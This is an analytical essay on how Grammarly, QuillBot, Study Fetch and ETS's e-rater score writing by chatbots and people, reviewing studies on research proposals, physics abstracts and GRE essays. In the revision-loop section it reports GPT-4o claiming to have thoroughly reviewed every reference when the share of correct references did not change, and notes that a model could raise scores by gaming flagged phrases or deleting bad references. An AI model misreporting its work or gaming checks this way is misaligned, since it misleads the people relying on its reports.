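Iswara and colleagues found that Grammarly's score for an identical text occasionally changed by one or two points when they resubmitted it at a different time. They don't report how many texts they resubmitted or how much time had passed, so their observation can't be used to estimate how reliable the scores are. Changes of that size are small compared with the gap between Feathers's two essays, but a two-point change is about half of the 3.8-point gain that the Jakarta students made.

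A change in Grammarly's scores could come from a software update or from a change in the other users' documents that its percentile is based on. Either could shift every score in the same direction, so averaging over many essays would not remove the error.

Settings can also change the result on the same day. Martínez-Carrasco and Chabert left Grammarly on American English, its default, and it flagged the British forms in their students' letters. They excluded those flags from their analysis, but a user who reads only the overall score cannot.

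Formatting might also affect the results, especially for chatbot text, which often has headings and bullet points. A Grammarly technical lead told Ranalli and Yamashita in 2019 that some checks ran only on sentences that ended with punctuation. If this is still true, adding full stops to list items could produce new flags. QuillBot may be less sensitive to symbols. When the reviewer in TechTarget's *Hands-on with QuillBot AI* pasted in pages written in Markdown, the formatting code that many chatbots use, the grammar checker ignored the hashtags and brackets.

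Scores differ between products by much more than one or two points. Grammarly and Writable ranked Feathers's two essays in opposite orders. The essay that scored 25 on Grammarly got 12.06 out of 18 on Writable, and the one that scored 73 on Grammarly got 6.96 on Writable. Converting the scores to a common scale wouldn't change this. Feathers picked these essays to illustrate the problem, so they are weak evidence of how often such reversals happen. They are still a good reason not to substitute one product's score for another's.

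Two products can both be usually right and still produce very different error counts. In the essays Ranalli and Yamashita studied, Grammarly made 1,412 flags, 88% of them correct, and Word made 780, 92% of them correct. Word checked for far fewer kinds of error, so an error-density score based on its flags would have made the same students look much more accurate.

### A preference for concision

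Ranalli and Yamashita turned off Grammarly's style checks because advice such as avoiding the passive voice is hard to judge as right or wrong. An ordinary user's score can reflect such advice, much of which favours shorter sentences.

In *Can Grammarly and ChatGPT accelerate language change?*, Rudnicka (2023) took 100 sentences from a large collection of American English, chosen because each contained "in order to", which Grammarly flags as wordy. She ran them through Grammarly and accepted every suggestion. All 100 became shorter, and the average length fell from 17.6 words to 14.9. Replacing "in order to" with "to" saves two words, which is most of the average reduction of 2.7, so the result doesn't show that Grammarly would shorten 100 ordinary sentences.

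Grammarly applied one preference uniformly, objecting to the phrase in short and long sentences alike, though the phrase is correct English and writers sometimes choose it for clarity or formality. Some of the edits also damaged the meaning. In one sentence, people needed a warehouse before they could buy materials, but the edited version was "even buying materials would need a warehouse".

The Spanish students' letters are better evidence of a general preference, because nobody had selected them for wordy phrases. "Wordy sentence" was the most common flag, with 353 cases, and together with complaints about the passive voice it made up about a third of the flags that Martínez-Carrasco and Chabert classified. Some of those sentences probably were too long. But Martínez-Carrasco and Chabert object that the students were trying to show they could handle formal and complex English, as an examiner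 would expect, and that the passives often served a purpose. A preference for short sentences may be part of what the score should measure in a business email, but in an advanced language exam it can penalise the skill being tested.

Style flags can also reverse a comparison between groups. El Ebyary (2022), in *Native and non-native speakers' reaction to Grammarly-flagged errors*, found that native speakers received more Grammarly flags overall than non-native speakers, although the non-native speakers received more grammar flags. Someone who saw only the totals could conclude that the native speakers had weaker English. In the TOEFL essays, LanguageTool's style flags had a slight positive correlation with the human scores (0.10), while its grammar and spelling flags were associated with lower scores. There were only 99 style flags in 480 essays, so this is weak evidence that wordiness helps,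 but it doesn't support treating style flags as errors.

Chatbots may also avoid the phrases that checkers flag as wordy. When Rudnicka asked ChatGPT to improve the same 100 sentences, it removed "in order to" from 95 of them and cut the average length to 14.4 words. The new versions were harder to read by the Flesch formula, which estimates difficulty from sentence and word length. They scored 54.7, against 61.6 for the originals, and lower scores mean harder text. Newer chatbots may write differently, but one that avoids flagged phrases will have an advantage over a person who uses them, even if readers think the two texts are equally good. For example, under Writer's formula, five wordiness flags in a 750-word essay would lower a perfect clarity score from 100 to 67.

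## Studies that used Grammarly and QuillBot scores as evidence about ChatGPT

Researchers began scoring ChatGPT's writing with Grammarly within weeks of its release in November 2022. *The Turing Deception* (Noever and Ciolino, 2022) compared Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence with three texts that ChatGPT wrote in response to it. Turing's paper scored 63. ChatGPT's two summaries of the paper scored 77 and 84, and ChatGPT's answers to Turing's questions scored 77.

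Grammarly raised 501 correctness alerts in Turing's 11,729-word paper, about 43 per 1,000 words, compared with 4 to 15 per 1,000 in ChatGPT's texts. Yet few readers would prefer ChatGPT's summaries to the paper. Noever and Ciolino point out that differences between British and American usage can affect the scores.

The two summaries also give a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. Their prompts differed only by a line break, but their scores were seven points apart. Researchers who score one text per condition could mistake a gap of that size for a real difference between the conditions.

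### Six research proposals

Ren and Wang (2025), in *Assisting Research Proposal Writing with Large Language Models*, used such scores as their main measure of how well GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT, writes research proposals. GPT-4o wrote two proposals of about 2,000 words on each of three education topics: the agency of university students, the agency of university teachers, and the identity of university teachers. The "GPT-only" version came from a single prompt. For the "GPT-assisted" version, Ren and Wang first uploaded ten relevant documents for the model to use as references.

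They then ran every proposal through three products and averaged the scores. Study Fetch, an AI study platform, assessed the parts of each proposal, including the research problem, literature review, methodology and references. QuillBot assessed grammar, fluency, clarity and engagement. Ren and Wang describe Grammarly's score as a measure of word choice and readability, although it is a percentile that ranks a document against those of other users. They also checked by hand whether each reference was correct.

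| Proposal | Study Fetch | QuillBot | Grammarly | Average | Correct references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student agency, GPT-only | 71 | 81 | 92 | 81.33 | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |
| Student agency, GPT-assisted | 79 | 87 | 94 | 86.67 | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Teacher agency, GPT-only | 81 | 82 | 92 | 85.00 | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Teacher agency, GPT-assisted | 82 | 83 | 95 | 86.67 | 7 of 18 (38.89%) |
| Teacher identity, GPT-only | 82 | 81 | 91 | 84.67 | 9 of 9 (100%) |
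| Teacher identity, GPT-assisted | 72 | 81 | 92 | 81.67 | 10 of 10 (100%) |

Grammarly's scores range from 91 to 95, QuillBot's from 81 to 87, and Study Fetch's from 71 to 82. In a simple average, the product with the widest spread has the most influence on the ranking. If each product's share is measured by how closely its scores move with the average, Study Fetch accounts for about 63% of the variation in the averages, QuillBot for 23% and Grammarly for 14%. On teacher identity, for example, the GPT-assisted version averaged three points less than the GPT-only version. QuillBot scored the two versions the same and Grammarly scored the assisted one slightly higher, so the drop came entirely from Study Fetch.

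The products also ranked the proposals differently. The GPT-only proposal on teacher identity got Study Fetch's joint highest score, QuillBot's joint lowest and Grammarly's lowest. An average of 84.67 doesn't show these differences or which product was right.

The scores are weak evidence of whether uploading documents helped. The assisted versions averaged 1.33 points higher across the three topics, but they scored 5.34 points higher on student agency and 3 points lower on teacher identity. With one text in each condition, Ren and Wang can't separate the effect of the documents from the ordinary variation between two runs of GPT-4o. They also report only one score per product for each text. Iswara and colleagues saw Grammarly's score for an unchanged text move by a point or two, which is a large part of the four-point range here.

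### The argument for objectivity

Ren and Wang argue that human evaluation is slow, subjective and inconsistent, and that their method is more objective. They chose the three products for their advanced algorithms, continuous updates, alignment with educational standards and transparent feedback.

The method is objective in one useful sense, because a researcher's feelings about the topic have little effect on the score. But people chose the products and decided to weight them equally. Ren and Wang count the products' continuous updates as an advantage, although updates can also make the scores less consistent, and even a consistent score may not measure the quality of a proposal.

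Their premise about human judgment has some support. For *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts rated 50 research proposals from nine AI systems, and their scores correlated at only 0.56. One expert's rating is therefore a noisy measure of a proposal's quality. Researchers can reduce this noise by averaging several raters. If r is the correlation between two typical raters, the standard formula for the reliability of the average of k raters is:

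reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.56, the average of four raters would have a reliability of about 0.84. This assumes that the raters make independent errors.

*IdeaScientist* also used the experts' ratings to check its LLM graders. The best three graders' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59, about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Ren and Wang publish no comparable check, although they chose their topics partly because they had the expertise to judge the proposals.

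Agreement between several automated graders would not replace that check. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), language models agreed with each other more than with the human reviewers. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) found a sharper conflict in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*. They collected 32 one-page plans for eight research projects. Each project had one plan from a human researcher and one each from ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Four human reviewers, who didn't know who had written each plan, gave ChatGPT's plans the lowest average, 3.25 out of 5. Two AI reviewers gave the same plans the highest averages, 4.63 and 4.66.

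The human reviewers often disagreed, so their ranking of ChatGPT last is uncertain. Study Fetch, QuillBot and Grammarly may also behave differently from the two AI reviewers. But the AI scores alone gave no sign of a problem, because both AI reviewers put ChatGPT first.

Zhang (2025) makes a similar argument to Ren and Wang's in *Optimizing academic engagement and mental health through AI*, calling Grammarly objective and less open to the biases of human raters. Grammarly was the only measure of writing quality in Zhang's experiment with undergraduates in China. Some students wrote an essay with GPT-4 and guidance on using it, others had GPT-4 without guidance, and a control group had neither. Zhang describes the Grammarly score as running from 0 to 100 but reports group averages of 151.35, 129.61 and 109.61, which are impossible on that scale. Unless Zhang converted the scores in a way the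 article doesn't explain, the size of the reported improvement has no clear meaning. Zhang acknowledges that the score favours surface features and may miss argument, originality and the use of sources.

### A high score with mostly incorrect references

The reference check is the strongest part of Ren and Wang's study, because it compares the proposals with something outside the software. The GPT-assisted proposal on teacher agency had Grammarly's highest score, tied for Study Fetch's highest, and tied for the highest average, 86.67, but 11 of its 18 references were incorrect. The GPT-assisted proposal on teacher identity had no incorrect references, yet its average was the second lowest.

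Ren and Wang checked details of the references such as authors' names, titles, publishers and page numbers, but their percentages don't separate a wrong page number from a paper that doesn't exist. An invented paper is a more serious error because it could leave part of a literature review without support.

The failure is unsurprising for Grammarly and QuillBot, whose scores Ren and Wang describe in terms of language. It is more revealing for Study Fetch, whose assessment includes references. A grader can check that a proposal has a reference list in the expected format without verifying that the sources are real.

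Uploading real documents didn't fix the incorrect references either. Across the three topics, 21 of 33 references (64%) were correct in the assisted proposals, compared with 18 of 27 (67%) in the GPT-only ones. Some in-text citations used a file name, such as "Document 1", instead of the author and year.

Six proposals are too few to estimate how scores and references are related in general. The correlation in the table is about −0.36, but replacing one or two proposals could reverse its sign. But a single case is enough to show that a proposal can get a top average while most of its references are wrong. Ren and Wang were right to report the reference check separately, because adding it to the average could have hidden the problem.

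### Feeding the scores back to the model

Ren and Wang then gave GPT-4o its scores as feedback on weaknesses such as clarity and fluency, asked it to revise the proposal, and scored the revision with the same three products. They repeated this until the proposal met their standard.

All six averages rose. The assisted proposal on teacher identity gained the most, from 81.67 to 90.67, and the assisted one on student agency gained the least, from 86.67 to 90. Ren and Wang conclude that the method significantly improves the quality of the content.

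Some of the improvement may be real. If Study Fetch flagged a weak methodology section and GPT-4o added a sensible sampling plan, the proposal got better. But GPT-4o could also have raised the scores by replacing phrases that the software marks down or adding headings that it scores highly. The final scores don't show which of these happened, because they come from the same products that supplied the feedback.

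Stopping once a draft reaches a target score can also make the writing seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose the scores of equally good drafts vary randomly around an average of 87, with a standard deviation of two points. Each new draft then has about a 7% chance of reaching 90, so someone who keeps asking for drafts has about an even chance of getting one that does within ten attempts. Ren and Wang don't give their target score or the number of rounds it took to reach it, so readers can't tell how much this matters.

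As a fairly simple outside check, education researchers could read the first and last versions of each proposal, without knowing which was which, and choose the better one. Controlled experiments on revision loops need this kind of comparison to show whether the writing improved or only the scores did.

Ren and Wang did have an outside check for a second loop, in which they asked GPT-4o to correct its references. They gave it a formatting guide, told it to look for errors and invented sources, and repeated the request over several rounds. Results differed widely between the proposals:

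| Proposal | Correct references before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Student agency, GPT-only | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Student agency, GPT-assisted | 80% | 100% |
| Teacher agency, GPT-only | 40% | 80% |
| Teacher agency, GPT-assisted | 38.89% | 44.4% |
| Teacher identity, both versions | 100% | 100% |

The rise in the share of correct references from 40% to 80% is better evidence of improvement than any of the content scores, because people checked the references. But GPT-4o could have raised the percentage by deleting bad references as well as by correcting them. If four out of ten references were correct at first, deleting five bad ones would give 80%, and so would correcting four.

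In an exchange that Ren and Wang print in part, GPT-4o replied that it had thoroughly reviewed every reference in the GPT-only proposal on student agency, but the share of correct references didn't change. In the assisted proposal on teacher agency, that share rose by only 5.6 percentage points. That proposal's content average started at 86.67 and must have reached at least 90, because no proposal gained less than 3.84%. If the same draft went through both loops, it reached that average with mistakes still in over half of its references.

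### Physicists' abstracts before and after ChatGPT

In *Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2024) used Grammarly to examine whether the English in physics abstracts improved after ChatGPT's release, especially among authors who were not native speakers.

Xu and colleagues collected 1,869 abstracts by 501 first authors in 32 countries, all from two areas of condensed matter physics on the preprint server arXiv. The papers appeared between January 2020 and May 2023, and every author had published both before and after ChatGPT's release. They left out Russia, Venezuela and Asian countries, where authors might not have had formal access to ChatGPT. They also removed the abstracts with the top and bottom 1% of scores.

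A simple before-and-after comparison could mistake other changes for an effect of ChatGPT. Authors gain experience, for example, and their co-authors change. Xu and colleagues therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, with native English speakers as the comparison group. Grammarly's average score rose from 85.98 to 87.45 for non-native speakers and from 87.90 to 88.25 for native speakers. The difference between the two changes is:

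(87.45 − 85.98) − (88.25 − 87.90) = 1.47 − 0.35 = 1.12

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues estimated the difference with a statistical model that also allows for fixed differences between authors and for changes from year to year:

score = author effect + year effect + β × (non-native author, after release) + controls + error

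The term in brackets is 1 for abstracts by non-native authors after the release and 0 for all others, so β is the estimated effect. This effect was 1.05 points without controls and 0.81 points with all nine controls, which included abstract length and whether a co-author was a native speaker. Both estimates were statistically significant. Grammarly also flagged 0.99 fewer issues per abstract, and the overall average was 8.40 issues.

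An improvement of about one point is small, about a tenth of the scores' standard deviation of 8.30. The effect on people who used ChatGPT could be larger, because the estimate also includes non-native authors who never used it. Native speakers who used it would also have reduced the difference between the groups.

The estimate was fairly robust when Xu and colleagues changed the analysis. It was 0.97 with quarterly data and 0.71 when they excluded papers from December 2022, the first month after the release, although the evidence for the second figure was weaker. The results for separate language groups are less convincing. Xu and colleagues report a significant improvement for speakers of French, Italian and other Latin languages but not for speakers of Germanic languages, even though the estimated effect was slightly larger for the Germanic group (0.87 points against 0.81). The Germanic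 estimate was less precise because that group had fewer authors. The largest estimate, 6.86 points for Finnish and Hungarian speakers, comes from only nine authors.

Grammarly's score suits this study better than it suits Ren and Wang's. Xu and colleagues mainly make a claim about English, and the software detects many of the errors non-native writers make. They also compare changes over time, so a bias that affects all the abstracts equally cancels out. With 1,869 abstracts, random changes of a point or two in individual scores matter much less than with six proposals.

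The design can't remove any bias Grammarly has towards ChatGPT's style. If Grammarly gives higher scores to phrases that ChatGPT uses, the scores of non-native authors will rise as they adopt the chatbot. This would still be evidence that their writing had changed, but weaker evidence that it had improved. The fall in flagged issues makes a real reduction in errors plausible, although nobody checked the flags by hand.

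The score also depends on things other than errors. In the model with all controls, an abstract with 100 more words scored about three points lower, a larger difference than the estimated effect of ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that longer abstracts are less well written, but it could also mean that they contain more things to flag.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that Grammarly may miss some nuances of academic writing, and they recommend trying other tools. They also note that their study covered a short period, only abstracts, and no chatbot other than ChatGPT. They couldn't always find out where authors grew up, so they inferred each author's native language from the country of their institution, which would count a French physicist at an American university as a native English speaker.

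Better English doesn't show that the physics improved. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared writing complexity with publication in a much larger collection of preprints. They measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether each paper had later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI assistance, but a lower chance among papers with them. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference.

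Their method of detecting AI assistance is imperfect, and publication is only a rough measure of scientific merit. They also studied complexity, not Grammarly scores, and their papers predate the more capable models of the past two years. But their results show that a language measure can correlate with quality in human writing yet have no correlation, or even a negative one, when authors use AI.

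### Three graders and eight essays

*Developing Critical Thinking in Second Language Learners* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025) compared Grammarly with two other graders on the same essays. Ten students who spoke English as a second language had 40 minutes to write a short argument about whether social media is good or bad for society, and all could use ChatGPT. Suh and colleagues randomly assigned five to a framework of questions to ask the chatbot, such as what positions they could take, and let the other five use the chatbot as they liked. Two students in the framework group didn't finish, so the final comparison was between three essays from that group and five from the other.

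| Grader | Framework group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Grammarly | 90.6 | 92.2 |
| ChatGPT | 74 | 72.2 |
| Course instructor | 35 | 56 |

Grammarly and the instructor both scored the control group higher, Grammarly by 1.6 points and the instructor by 21. ChatGPT scored the framework group slightly higher. The instructor's gap should be even larger, because the table gives one control essay a total of 70 when its four marks add up to 80. With the correct total, the control group's average is 58.

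Across the eight finished essays, the correlation between ChatGPT's marks and the instructor's is close to zero. ChatGPT gave one essay in the framework group 78, its second-highest mark, and the instructor gave it 20, the lowest mark for any finished essay. Both graders gave their lowest marks to the two unfinished essays.

The disagreement could come partly from the criteria. Grammarly assessed correctness, clarity, engagement and delivery, while the instructor looked for a clear thesis, evidence, counterarguments and a compelling summary. But ChatGPT and the instructor disagreed even on evidence, which both marked out of 25. ChatGPT gave the framework group an average of 17.7 and the control group 17, while the instructor gave them 10 and 17.

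Suh and colleagues conclude from ChatGPT's marks that the framework improved clarity, coherence and the use of evidence, although they acknowledge that the graders' results conflict. The data are too limited to support that conclusion. ChatGPT's marks within the control group ranged from 68 to 81, so a difference of 1.8 points between such small groups could easily be chance. The larger gap in the instructor's marks is also uncertain, because only one person gave those marks and the framework group had only three essays.

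The study's grading plan gave the instructor 40% of the total and Grammarly and ChatGPT 30% each. Applying these weights to the published averages gives the framework group 63.4 and the control group 71.7. Essentially the whole gap comes from the instructor's scores, because the small differences in Grammarly's and ChatGPT's scores almost cancel out.

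## The GRE scoring engine on 2,000 generated essays

Eight essays are too few to show how much a grader disagrees with human readers. Zhong and colleagues collected 2,000 essays that language models wrote in response to GRE questions. Professional GRE raters scored every essay, and so did e-rater, the engine ETS uses alongside those raters in the real exam.

### How e-rater calculates a score

E-rater measures several features of an essay, multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results. With the seven features that Zhong and colleagues report, the equation looks like this:

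predicted score = b₀ + b₁ × grammar + b₂ × usage + b₃ × mechanics + b₄ × style + b₅ × organisation + b₆ × development + b₇ × word complexity

| Feature | What e-rater measures |
|---|---|
| Grammar | Rate of errors such as run-on sentences and wrong pronouns |
| Usage | Rate of errors such as missing or wrong articles |
| Mechanics | Rate of errors in punctuation, capital letters and hyphens |
| Style | Rate of problems such as repeated or inappropriate words |
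| Organisation | Logarithm of the number of discourse units, such as a thesis, a main idea or a conclusion |
| Development | Logarithm of the average length of a discourse unit |
| Word complexity | Average word length |

The weights come from essays that human raters have already scored. *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000) describes an early version that used least-squares regression, which chooses weights to minimize the squared differences between predicted and human scores. It could extract 50 to 60 features and kept the 8 to 12 that best predicted the scores on each essay question. It then rounded the prediction to a whole number from 0 to 6. The latest release has nine features, including measures of sentence variety and natural word combinations, according to *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses*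 (Zhang, Badola and colleagues, 2026).

Some of the features' names suggest more than the features measure. A 70-word passage that repeats one point gets the same development value as one full of evidence. Because the number of units times their average length is the word count, organisation and development add up to roughly the logarithm of the essay's length. None of the seven features checks whether a reason supports a conclusion. ETS's *e-rater Scoring Engine* acknowledges that the engine can't read, and so can't evaluate essays the way human raters do.

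The weights matter a great deal, but the only readily available figures are old and second-hand. TOEFL Resources' *How does the TOEFL e-rater Work?* repeats a 2010 breakdown for the TOEFL, in which development made up 29% of the score and style 3%. The GRE weights may be quite different.

### The evidence on human writers

Powers and colleagues tested e-rater on essays by prospective graduate students from 26 American colleges and universities. Two human raters gave the same score to 68% of the essays and were within one point of each other on 99%. E-rater matched an individual rater on 48% and was within one point on 94%. Random scores on a six-point scale would match 17% of the time and be within one point 44% of the time.

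E-rater's average scores were also close to those of the human raters. On essays that argued a position on an issue, e-rater averaged 3.7 and the human raters 3.8. On essays that criticised someone else's argument, both averaged 3.3. Least-squares regression makes the averages match on the essays used to fit the weights. They should also match on new essays by similar writers, but may not for a different kind of writer.

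Agreement with raters is only indirect evidence of validity, as Powers and colleagues point out, because raters and software could both be rewarding something irrelevant, such as length. So they also compared the scores with signs of writing skill from outside the test. About 1,700 students supplied usable data, including coursework, grades and an assessment of their own writing. These are some of the correlations, for students who had written one essay of each type:

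| Outside indicator | One rater | Two raters | E-rater | One rater and e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework, graded by trained readers | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Grades in courses with a lot of writing | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Students' comparison of their writing with their peers' | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Accomplishments such as published articles | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

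All the correlations are modest, partly because the indicators are unreliable. Scores on two pieces of coursework by the same student correlated at only 0.40. E-rater did somewhat worse than a single human rater on most indicators. Adding it to one human rater was nearly as good as adding a second for predicting course grades, but not for predicting the quality of coursework.

This is decent evidence for using e-rater as a second opinion on student essays, and ETS uses it that way in the GRE, combining its scores with human ratings. But the evidence comes from a version of the engine with different features from today's, and from essays that people wrote themselves.

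### Ten models and two questions

Zhong and colleagues chose ten models, three from mid-2024 and seven from mid-2023. Five were from OpenAI or Google, and the other five were open-weight models, including Meta's original Llama and two adapted versions of it, Vicuna and Koala.

Each model answered two published GRE questions 100 times. One was whether governments should refuse to fund scientific research whose consequences are unclear, and the other was whether understanding a society requires studying its major cities. The prompts added only a request for about 500 words to the official wording. The raters scored each essay from 0 to 6 without knowing that language models had written any of them.

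| Model | Year | Human average | E-rater average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 2024 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 2024 | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Bard | 2023 | 4.02 | 4.71 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna | 2023 | 3.88 | 4.55 | 0.67 |
| Mistral | 2023 | 3.85 | 4.53 | 0.68 |
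| Koala | 2023 | 3.79 | 4.45 | 0.66 |
| Llama (original) | 2023 | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater ranked the ten models in the same order as the human raters, except that it swapped the top two. Part of that match is luck, since the human averages for Vicuna, Mistral and Koala are within 0.09 points of each other. The raters scored Gemini above GPT-4o by a margin small enough to be chance, but e-rater scored GPT-4o above Gemini by a margin much too large to be chance.

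E-rater scored every model higher than the human raters did, by 0.77 points on average. It gave about 75% of the essays a 5 or a 6, while the raters gave those scores to 27%. If a group of students averaged 4.8 with both kinds of grader, they would outscore all ten models on the human scores, though Gemini only narrowly, but five of the models would outscore them on e-rater's.

The inflation is also uneven, so subtracting a constant wouldn't correct it. It is most extreme for the original Llama. Raters gave 78% of its essays a 2 or lower, which on the GRE scale means seriously flawed or worse, while e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or higher. Llama had no training in following instructions, and many of its essays may have failed to answer the question. Hao notes that automated scoring systems usually screen out off-topic and repetitive essays before scoring, so a live exam might have caught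 some of these.

Uneven inflation also distorts measurements of progress. Google's average score rose by 0.76 points from Bard to Gemini with the raters, but by only 0.37 with e-rater. OpenAI's rose by 0.14 from GPT-4 to GPT-4o with the raters and by 0.31 with e-rater. Someone who used only e-rater would conclude that the two companies had improved by similar amounts.

Even if e-rater ranks models well, it may not rank one model's essays well. It gave 98% of GPT-4's essays a 5, while the human raters split them almost evenly between 4 and 5, with a few 6s. (The published percentages of 6s for GPT-4 and Bard appear to be swapped, because the averages only work if they are switched back.) Because e-rater's scores varied so little and their average was half a point above the human raters' average, QWK for GPT-4's essays couldn't have exceeded about 0.09, even if e-rater had given its few higher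 and lower scores to the right essays.

### What the features show

Zhong and colleagues also computed e-rater's features for 200 human essays, 100 for each question, drawn at random from GRE tests taken in 2021. In the first four rows below, a value closer to zero means fewer errors.

| Feature | Human | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Llama (original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −0.082 | −0.075 | −0.080 | −0.081 |
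| Usage | −0.076 | −0.035 | −0.059 | −0.041 |
| Mechanics | −0.103 | −0.050 | −0.048 | −0.036 |
| Style | −0.333 | −0.328 | −0.317 | −0.344 |
| Organisation | 2.114 | 2.457 | 2.344 | 1.830 |
| Development | 4.290 | 3.794 | 3.824 | 4.428 |
| Word complexity | 5.111 | 5.895 | 6.100 | 4.648 |

Zhang and colleagues define the grammar, usage and mechanics features as minus the square root of the number of errors per word. If the 2024 study used the same definition, the human essays had roughly 11 mechanics errors per 1,000 words and GPT-4o's had 2.5. The gap in grammar errors was much smaller, with about 6.7 per 1,000 words in the human essays and 5.6 in GPT-4o's.

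Human essays scored higher on development than those of nine of the ten models. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that human writing is strong in structure and coherence, but the feature measures how long an essay's units are, which doesn't support that reading. Undoing the logarithms gives about 8 units of 73 words in a typical human essay and 12 units of 44 words in one by GPT-4o. The human essays were also longer overall, while the models were working to a limit of about 500 words. The original Llama was the only model to score higher than the human writers on development, and the raters thought its essays were by far the worst.

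### Is the engine flawed?

As of June 2026, Hao thinks that e-rater's assumption that good language goes with good reasoning no longer holds, but that e-rater itself isn't flawed. The overall results fit this view, but the details fit it less well.

Essays from all ten models outperformed the human ones on usage and mechanics, but those from eight models did worse on style, so Hao's statement that generated essays consistently outperformed human ones on language-related features is only partly right. Judging by the standard errors that Zhong and colleagues report, the average word length in GPT-4o's essays was nearly four standard deviations above the human average, compared with about two for mechanics and half of one for grammar. Depending on how the engine weights each feature, long words could have raised GPT-4o's scores more than correct grammar and mechanics did. ETS could settle this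 by publishing how many points each feature added.

Clean language alone doesn't explain the inflation. Koala had the fewest grammar and mechanics errors, but its scores were inflated by a typical amount. Llama's scores were inflated more than twice as much as any other model's, even though it made more mechanics errors than seven of the others and used the shortest words. The ten models' average scores span 1.28 points from e-rater and 2.96 from the raters, so the size of the inflation depends mostly on how much the raters found wrong that e-rater doesn't measure.

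The raters could be part of the explanation. Nobody told them that the essays came from language models, but they may have guessed. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), university admissions staff gave markedly lower scores to essays they thought were very likely AI-generated, although weaker content could also explain some of that difference. GRE raters who read dozens of similar answers to the same question might have become suspicious or bored. But GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Gemini produced the essays that were most similar in meaning, and their scores were among the least inflated. Llama's essays were about as varied as human ones. Suspicion or boredom might account for a few tenths of a point, but it doesn't explain this pattern.

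More seriously, Zhong and colleagues report no scores for the 200 human essays. If the same raters had also scored those essays half a point below e-rater, much of e-rater's apparent inflation would be the raters' usual strictness. That strictness still couldn't explain why the difference is 0.30 for one model and 2.22 for another.

Whether to call the engine flawed depends on what its score is supposed to mean. The score predicts reasonably well how a rater would score a student's essay, but it was known to be an incomplete measure of analytical writing before chatbots could write essays. ETS (2020) listed the ability to identify and evaluate the structure of an argument as a goal of ongoing research, and critics had already fooled e-rater with nonsense. Human writers rarely exposed this gap because few of them produce polished prose without substance. The assumption that Hao describes did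 change, but the engine had relied on it instead of measuring the argument.

The result doesn't hold for every feature-based scorer either, since *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation* (2023) found that other such scorers rated human text considerably higher than GPT text.

### Models from 2023 and 2024

Even the newest models in the study are more than two years old, so the averages are a poor guide to how well current models write. Zhong and colleagues promised to follow up as models changed, but Hao's 2026 article still relies on the journal version of the study, and there seem to be no published e-rater scores for newer models.

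These results don't show that inflation will continue, either. E-rater's maximum score is 6, and GPT-4o already averaged 5.32. If a current model earned an average of 5.8 from human raters, e-rater could inflate that average by at most 0.2, and might well score the essays too low. The bunching of scores would probably get worse, because e-rater would have even less room to distinguish a good essay from an excellent one.

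E-rater's inflation could also depend on the prompt, since a user can ask a model for less clean prose than it writes by default. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to imitate essays by American schoolchildren, including weak ones, its essays had slightly more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics than the children's own.

### Screening and reweighting

As one remedy, Hao proposes identifying generated essays before scoring them, where the rules forbid AI. Zhong and colleagues trained classifiers to do this with the same seven features that e-rater scores. When the training and test essays came from the same model, the classifiers were right 95% to 99.5% of the time. Classifiers that used perplexity did slightly better for most models. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, in this case the much older GPT-2. Many classifiers also worked on essays from models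 they hadn't been trained on.

These tests used equal numbers of human and generated essays, so a smaller share of the flags were wrong than would be in an exam where most essays are human. The classifier for GPT-4o caught 98.5% of that model's essays and wrongly flagged about 1% of the human ones. If 50 essays in 1,000 were generated, it would flag about 49 of them and nine or ten of the 950 human essays, so around one flag in six would be wrong. Zhong and colleagues expect accuracy to fall when people revise the generated text.

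Screening can protect an exam, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how well a chatbot writes, because it would reject every essay.

Another proposal is to change the weights. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated Essays*, a retitled version of the study that they last revised in October 2025, call for recalibrated weights and for new features that capture deeper thinking. Of the two, the new features matter more. Imagine a scorer with a single feature, cleanness, on a scale from 0 to 100:

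| Essay | Cleanness | Score = 1 + 0.04 × cleanness | Score = 2.2 + 0.02 × cleanness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak student | 40 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Strong student | 80 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Chatbot with a good argument | 100 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Chatbot with no argument | 100 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

Halving the weight lowers the chatbots' scores by 0.8 points, but it also halves the gap between the two students, and the two chatbots still tie. To give the chatbots different scores, the scorer needs a feature that depends on the argument.

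### Training scorers on generated essays

Developers could also add generated essays to the training data. Hao doesn't propose this, and the researchers who have tried it mostly did so to make up for a shortage of student essays.

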